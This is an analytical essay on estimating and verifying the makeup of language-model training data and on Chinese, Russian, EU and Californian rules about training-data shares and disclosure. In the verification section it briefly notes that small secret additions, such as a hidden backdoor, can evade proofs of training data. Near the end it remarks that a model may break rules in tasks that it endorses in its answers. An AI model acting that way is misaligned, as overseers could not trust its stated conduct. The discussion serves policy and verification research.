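An outsider rarely has the corpus, but many developers publish their tokenizers. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on the sample. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge was a semicolon followed by a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of program code.

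Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from this order to the shares. At each step, the merged pair must have been the most common one in the mixture. Suppose that "t" followed by "h" occurs 10 times per thousand bytes of English and twice in code, while a semicolon and line break never occur together in English but occur 12 times in code. If "th" came first and the English share is *a*, then

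$$10a + 2(1-a) \geq 12(1-a)$$

so English makes up at least half the text. Each further merge narrows the possibilities, and a computer can search for the shares that best fit all of them.

In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five categories, the estimated shares had a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points for languages and 0.06 for programming languages. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for five kinds of English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers, because these share most of their vocabulary. (These figures are square roots of the published average squared errors.) Medicine was not among the categories. With an error of 1.3 points, a true share of 2% could easily be estimated as 1% or 3%.

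The method needs sample text for every category, and its accuracy depends on which sample is used. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia as the sample text to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. An outsider who can't see the developer's sources is closer to the Wikipedia case.

A more basic problem is that developers may build the tokenizer on different text from the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated from the first Llama model's tokenizer that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training text, but Meta had reported a share of 4.5% for the model. For Llama 3, Meta extended OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer. About 48% of the text used for the extension was in languages other than English, compared with about 8% of the model's training tokens. Some Olmo models reuse the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, another team's model,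 so it contains no information about the Olmo models' own mixture. A developer could also reuse a tokenizer to hide a domain's share.

Later work has improved the estimates but has not removed this problem. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses each token's position in the vocabulary to estimate how often it occurred, then adds up these estimates by category. In a test on the tokenizer of SmolLM, an open model with a published mixture, the estimated shares had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the older method. The new method works only for BPE tokenizers, and it estimates the shares of languages more accurately than those of subjects.

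*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) also uses the model's weights. It analyses a Qwen model, starting from 243 unused vocabulary entries, whose weights show roughly what to expect for a token that never appeared in the training data. Converting differences in weights into amounts of text requires knowing the mixture, which Qwen's developers don't disclose, so the paper works through six possible mixtures.

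### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Another approach is to test whether individual texts were in the training data. Models usually predict text they trained on a little better than similar text they didn't, and membership inference tests measure this difference. In one of the strongest, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the model being tested is closer to in how well it predicts the text.

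Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training set, works poorly for large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the test on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In practical settings the AUC stayed below 0.7, which means the test scored a training text above a text from outside the training set less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

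A tester with a copy of PubMed and a perfect test of whether a document was in the training data could find out how much of PubMed the developer used. To calculate PubMed's share of the training data, the tester would also need to know how often each article appeared and how much text the run contained in total. The developer would have to provide both figures.

### Proofs of training data

With the developer's cooperation, outsiders can check much more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a procedure for checking a developer's account of a whole training run:

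1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the dataset. The hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the text. Changing one character of the data changes both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same run.
2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints.
3. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints and measures the loss on a 1% sample of the text. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so the improvement should appear at the checkpoint where the developer's records place that text.
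4. The verifier retrains a few suspicious stretches and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation for any retraining the verifier does. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and found the same pattern of memorisation in Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

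The loss test detected when a developer had secretly left out as little as 5% of the text in a stretch of training. It would be useful against a developer who claims to make five passes through its medical text but makes only four. Secret additions are harder to detect because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining detected an extra 5% of program code in a single stretch, but the procedure would miss modest additions in a few stretches.

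This gap matters less for measuring a domain's share than for detecting a hidden backdoor, which may need very little text. In the example, the developer would have to hide 100 billion extra tokens of ordinary text to lower the medical share of the whole corpus from 10% to 9.1%. But hiding the same amount in the final stage would halve that stage's medical share, from 30% to 15%.

The procedure doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training text doesn't exist in advance. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and sees the developer's data and model, which few companies would allow.

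### Proving a share without showing the data

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) propose ways to verify the makeup of training data while keeping the data secret. In the method that needs the least computation, the verifier trains many models on data with the required share and many on data with other shares, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their parameters. This requires access to the developer's parameters, and it can wrongly accept or reject too many models. Their cryptographic method splits the data between two servers that must not collude. The servers compute the share and retrain the model without either one seeing the data. This method is much more reliable but needs a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest keeping it for appeals and spot checks. They tested small models,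 including one that estimates age from X-rays of hands. For a large language model, even the first method would require pretraining many models just for comparison.

Special hardware is now a more practical option. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel and Nvidia chips that can run a program in protected memory and sign a record of what it did. A developer can use them to prove what share of a dataset has some property, and that a given model was trained on that dataset, while keeping the text secret. This method increased the time needed to measure a property of a large collection of books from 332 to 577 minutes when the text stayed on disk, but added almost no time when the text fitted in memory. The largest model the paper reports training from scratch this way was again the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Verifiers have to trust the chip makers, and the design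 doesn't protect against physical tampering with the hardware.

The model reads text from disk in random order, so the system tracks the text with a running hash that doesn't depend on the order. Reading a text five times gives a different hash from reading it once, so the hash could support a claim about repeats. But the hash alone can't show when the model read the text, so the developer would need a separate proof for the final stage of training.

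Zero-knowledge proofs establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, and they don't depend on trusted chips. Proving every step of training takes an enormous amount of computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) avoids this by proving only that a model is linked to a claimed dataset, which takes less than a second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, a much shorter process than pretraining.

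*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a simpler system, in which developers sign a statement of their dataset versions and sampling rules and tie it to the exact model file they release. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the developers could still have signed a false statement.

| What an outsider wants to know | What it takes | Does the developer have to cooperate? |
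|---|---|---|
| Language shares in the tokenizer's training text | The list of merges and sample text in each language | No, if the tokenizer is public |
| Whether the model trained on a particular text | The model's probabilities and many reference models | Not if the model is open, but the answer is unreliable |
| Stored share of medicine | The corpus and a definition of medicine | Yes, unless the corpus is public |
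| Sampled share over the whole run | The corpus and a log of what the model saw | Yes |
| Share in the final stage | The log for that stage, with checkpoints to test it against | Yes |

A proof of training data can show which texts the model was trained on, but someone still has to decide which of them are medical. If a developer ran the classifier from the earlier example on protected hardware, the hardware would sign a medical share of 6.8% for a corpus that is 2% medical. The signature would be valid because the program did compute that number. To catch the error, the verifier would need a written definition of medical text and permission to have doctors read a few thousand randomly chosen passages from the corpus.

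## Legal rules that set percentages for training data

A government that wants to set a domain's share of training data by law has to define the domain and the counting method clearly enough for developers to follow and inspectors to check. China has a standard with percentage limits on harmful training text, and Russia nearly adopted a law that would have reserved a special status for models trained entirely on domestic datasets. The European Union and California require developers to describe their training data. None of these rules sets a minimum percentage for a language or a subject such as medicine, though another country may have proposed one.

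### China's limits on harmful text

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard limits "illegal and unhealthy" information, which it divides into 29 types of risk. These include risks familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy, and political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image.

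| What the provider or assessor checks | Limit | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | At most 5% harmful | Main requirements |
| At least 4,000 training items of each type (text, images and so on), by hand | At least 96% acceptable | Reference appendix |
| At least 10% of the training data, by machine | At least 98% acceptable | Reference appendix |
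| A sample of the model's answers | At least 90% acceptable | Main requirements |

The 5% limit applies to each source separately. If a sample from a website contains more than 5% harmful material, the provider may not collect data from that website. If the provider discovers this only after collection, it may not train on the website's data. The provider must also filter all remaining data before training.

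Whether data passes the limit on harmful content can depend on whether "source" means a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Suppose a forum has a million pages and 20% of them are harmful. If the website is the source, it fails. If a supplier is the source and combines the forum with four million harmless pages, the collection is only 4% harmful and passes. The filtering step should still remove the harmful pages, but the limit on sources no longer excludes the forum.

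The manual check is statistically sound. It allows up to 160 harmful items in the sample of 4,000, and at that limit the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. A corpus of any size in which 5% of items were harmful would almost never pass.

The result of the machine check depends on the classifier. One that wrongly flags 5% of harmless text, like the invented classifier in the last section, would cause a clean corpus to fail. But if a developer uses the same classifier to filter the corpus and then to check it, the corpus will pass almost automatically, because the classifier will miss the same harmful text both times.

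Even an accurate check gives only loose control over what the model learns. If items are of similar length, 4% of the items in a 10-trillion-token corpus contain about 400 billion tokens. Waight and colleagues shifted a model's political answers with 6,400 articles, though they did so through concentrated further training. The limit on sources could also exclude text that makes a model easier to correct. 4chan posts had this effect in experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues.

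China's standard also requires providers that use foreign data to combine domestic and foreign sources "reasonably". It gives no number, and the appendix only tells assessors to look for a reasonable proportion within each batch of training data, so two assessors could disagree about the same corpus without either being wrong. The rule also does little to determine how much Chinese text is in the training data, because "foreign" means from outside mainland China. A Chinese-language page from Taiwan or Hong Kong counts as foreign, while an English page from a university in Beijing would count as domestic.

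### China's test of the answers

The 90% rule applies to the model's output. Assessors ask the model questions and count the answers that contain none of 31 risks, which are the 29 types plus serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical information. They judge the answers before any other software has processed them, so a provider can't pass by filtering a bad model's answers.

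The appendix recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others. Providers should update it at least monthly. They also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The questions it should answer matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise look very safe.

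A model can reach an overall pass mark of 90% while failing completely on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of four risks, a model could give harmful answers to all 200 questions on those risks and still pass if it answered the rest well. Fifty questions are also too few to measure a single risk precisely, because the margin of error is about eight percentage points at a true rate of 90%.

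A rule about training data and a rule that tests answers can give different results for the same model. A developer could clean the corpus thoroughly and then fine-tune the model into giving harmful answers, or train on a dirtier corpus and then correct the model well. Only the test of answers would rate the second model higher, as a user would want.

### Whether the Chinese standard is binding

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to comply. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB alone. The standard still has some force in practice, because Chinese rules from 2023 require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Its introduction describes it as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignored it would probably find registration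 harder.

CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. A company that releases a new model every few months has little time to repeat thousands of manual checks. But units of Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard, so these companies presumably regarded at least most of it as workable.

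### Russia's attempt to require domestic datasets

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft AI law on 18 March 2026. It proposed two categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national", which would receive state support and which the government could make compulsory for some uses. A law firm's summary, KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), lists three conditions for either label. All development and training would have to take place in Russia. Only Russian citizens and companies could develop, train and operate the model. The training datasets would also have to be compiled in Russia by Russian citizens and companies.

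The last condition amounted to a quota of 100% for both national and sovereign models. Another law firm's guide, *Закон об ИИ в России*, notes that the draft did not distinguish between the two.

News reports described the condition as a demand for Russian data. For instance, www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* (2026) refers to "data from Russian sources". The two law firms' summaries instead refer to who assembles a dataset and where. A Moscow company that downloaded a foreign web archive and cleaned it on its own servers might have argued that it had formed the dataset in Russia, even if most of the pages came from abroad. On that reading, a model trained on hardly any Russian text could meet the 100% requirement.

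Businesses read the condition strictly and objected. According to Antipov (2026), in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, the critics included the oil company Rosneft, the electricity grid company Rosseti and the telecoms company MegaFon. They warned that the requirements for data and developers would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20% to 40% and double the time to launch products. These are opponents' estimates, so they may well be too high. But the critics also pointed out that too little Russian text was openly available, and any high quota for a scarce domain has the same problem.

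Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that companies also said no existing Russian model met all the criteria, because every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets. Later tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe support at least the point about components. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the newspaper found that four of five leading Russian models were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. Yandex's documentation says the company started from Qwen's weights because this cut a full training cycle to about a tenth of the time.

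The government relaxed the bill's data rules before it rewrote the rest. On 21 May, *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (Soluyanov, 2026) described a version that let developers use any available dataset but kept the old title and a third category of "trusted" models. The June version had a new title, 13 articles instead of 21 and no "trusted" category. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports its official publication on 26 July.

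### What replaced the Russian data condition

The law as passed distinguishes sovereign models from national ones, but neither label depends on the origin of the training data. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that a Russian company must develop a sovereign model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use open-source components, including foreign ones. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models that businesses build on.

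A quota for domestic training data would be almost meaningless if companies were allowed to build on foreign models. If a company took a Qwen3 model, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on 1 trillion tokens of Russian text, it could truthfully say that its own training data was 100% Russian, even though that data would make up only 2.7% of the model's total training tokens.

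Both kinds of model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". This test applies to the finished model rather than the training text, but under the law, the government decides how to carry it out. Until a procedure is published, developers can't know what a model has to do to pass.

The law also includes measures meant to increase the supply of text. Developers of sovereign and national models may train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly accessible. The government can also give them access to data in state information systems. These measures address the shortage of text more directly than a quota does, although authors may object to not being paid.

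The labels take effect on 1 March 2027, when the government will also gain the power to reserve some uses for sovereign or national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that information systems already using other models by that date will be exempt until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

### What the EU and California make developers disclose

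The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the summary, in which developers describe the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used. For scraped text, they list the websites that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%.

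The summary does not show what share of the training data comes from each domain. Developers give the total amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Even if an outsider knew that a model in the middle band trained on 20 billion medical tokens, the medical share could be anything from 0.2% to 100%. A list of websites might show that the corpus included a medical publisher, but not how often the model trained on each article.

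Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission could fine a developer for a missing or misleading summary, but not for a low share of Danish in the training data, because the Act doesn't require any particular share.

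California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin, developers must post a description of their datasets on their websites, including the sources and owners, the types and numbers of data points, any use of synthetic data, and how they cleaned or modified the data. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since 2022, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so a hospital supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to publish a description.

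AB 2013 comes closer to revealing shares because it requires developers to report counts of data points. But developers may give these counts as general ranges, and a data point may be a whole document, so a source's share of data points can be very different from its share of tokens. The counts also leave out repeats. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's law against unfair competition.

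Industry groups objected that the disclosures could expose trade secrets. Goodwin also warns that developers who use other people's datasets or models may not be able to find out where the data came from or who owns it. A national-language developer that builds on Qwen would have this problem, because Alibaba hasn't published the full mixture.

### The case for a quota

A quota is easy to explain and has precedents in other fields. EU law requires video-on-demand services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works. A legislator who wants AI models to reflect a small country could reasonably ask why training data should not have a similar quota.

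A quota also gives developers a reason to pay for text that they might otherwise ignore. If every model sold to the state needed 2% Welsh in its training data, publishers and archives would have buyers for Welsh text, and digitising old newspapers might become worthwhile. A test of the finished model might not have this effect, because a developer could pass it by training on a small set of well-chosen examples.

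With proper records, an inspector can check a quota before anyone uses the model. The methods in the last section could confirm that the records match the training run. Checking a quota is attractive when the outcome is difficult to test, such as whether a model knows a region's minor writers and local history. An inspector can count the relevant books in the training data, even though nobody can write a test question about every writer and historical detail.

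A quota for training data is much further removed from what the public receives than a quota for video, which weakens the analogy between them. Viewers can watch the European films in a catalogue, but users of a language model never see the training text and get only what the model learned from it.

### How to meet a quota without improving the model

Suppose a law requires 10% of a model's training tokens to be in the national language. A developer plans a run of 10 trillion tokens and has 20 billion different tokens in that language, all written by people. These invented figures leave several ways to comply:

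| How the developer reaches 10% | National-language tokens in the run | Different tokens written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the collection 50 times | 1 trillion | 20 billion |
| Repeats it five times and adds 900 billion tokens of machine translation | 1 trillion | 20 billion |
| Reads it once, in a final stage of 200 billion tokens, and reports the share of that stage | 20 billion | 20 billion |
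| Obtains 80 billion more tokens and repeats everything ten times | 1 trillion | 100 billion |

Only the last developer has found more text by the country's own writers. The first has repeated text far more times than helped in most experiments, and may have made the model worse. The second has perhaps made the model more fluent, since even translated text contains the language's words and grammar, but the translations add little about the country. A developer could also reach the required percentage with product listings or weather bulletins, or by choosing a tokenizer that splits the language into more pieces, so that the same text counts as more tokens.

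The developer in the third row has done the least to meet the quota, yet its model may be better than the first developer's. Text near the end of training can have a large effect for its size, as the late examples in *Alignment Pretraining* did. Neither a rule that counted only the total nor one that counted only the final stage would measure how well the model performed in the language. The first would favour the 50 repeats over the well-timed final stage, and the second would do the opposite.

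A developer could also put all the required text at the start of the run, where the model may forget it. Baines and colleagues showed that a small number of fine-tuning examples can override the effect of even the text a model remembers. A ministry that wanted a model to have certain values could therefore get the full percentage of suitable text included and still end up with a model that acted against those values.

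A legislator can close some of these gaps with a longer rule that excludes machine translation, limits repeats to ten, specifies a unit of text and covers the whole run, including the training of any base model. But the limit on repeats would also limit the length of training. Repeating 20 billion different tokens ten times gives 200 billion, which is 10% of a run of 2 trillion tokens. A developer could not lawfully train for longer without finding more text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the quota could leave the country with weaker models in every field, including its own language.

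Requiring a fixed amount of text in the language would do less damage than requiring a percentage. The rule could require developers to include at least 20 billion different tokens of the language and train the model on them between three and ten times. Longer runs would then not need ever more repeats, and the language's share of the training data could fall as the run grew, as it did in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The amount would still need revising for different sizes of model, and it would not guarantee that the model learned the facts in the text. The rule might work well enough as a condition for a public grant, but it would be inadequate as a promise to patients or courts about what the model can do.

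### Testing the finished model

For most of these purposes, a government would do better to test for the outcome it wants. A health ministry could ask the model about drug doses, and a language board could have native speakers judge its letters and translations. The developer could then choose between pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval, and officials could repeat the test after every update. They could test a foreign model as easily as a domestic one, without seeing its training data.

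The obvious weakness is that developers can train for the test, which probably raised the scores of the fine-tuned models in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. A developer who knew which textbooks the examiners used could gain a similar advantage without making the model much more useful to doctors. Examiners therefore have to keep their questions secret and keep replacing them, which is expensive in a small language with few specialists. China's monthly updates are a sensible precaution, but they help less if the provider writes its own questions.

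A model may break rules in its work that it endorses in its answers, so a test of conduct has to include tasks as well as questions about what it would do. A pass mark should apply to each important subject separately, because an average can hide the kind of failure that the Chinese 90% rule would allow.

Tests of values also carry a political risk, because the state that writes the questions can require models to repeat the state's views. The Chinese list of risks already includes harm to the national image. Russia's test of "spiritual and moral values" could be just as restrictive, depending on the procedure the government adopts. Officials can also use a training quota to impose the state's views if they decide which texts count, but a test lets them reject a particular answer directly.

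### Better disclosure and more text

Disclosure suits buyers who can judge the information. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from four figures than from a long list of websites: the number of unique medical tokens, the average number of times they were repeated, and medical text's share of both the whole training run and its final stage. Ettinger and colleagues published enough about Olmo 3 for outsiders to work out most such figures for its broad domains. These figures reveal less about a company's suppliers than a list of datasets does, so they should raise fewer concerns about trade secrets. But a developer can choose a flattering definition of "medical", and even accurate figures don't show whether the model's answers are right.

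A government could address the shortage that made the Russian condition unworkable by paying for more text. It could digitise court judgments, commission textbooks or license newspapers, then publish the collection for any developer to use. In the invented example, 80 billion more tokens would let the developer reach 10% with ten repeats instead of fifty. The documents would be useful even if nobody changed a pretraining mixture, because a hospital or ministry could put them in a retrieval store and examiners could write test questions from them.

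Developers don't have to use a public corpus, and a foreign company may decide that a small language isn't worth the effort. The government could make its own purchases depend on a test in that language, which would give developers a reason to use the corpus without telling them how much of it to include. The government would also need to be careful about what goes into a corpus it pays for, because one that officials fill with their own press releases could spread the state's opinions.
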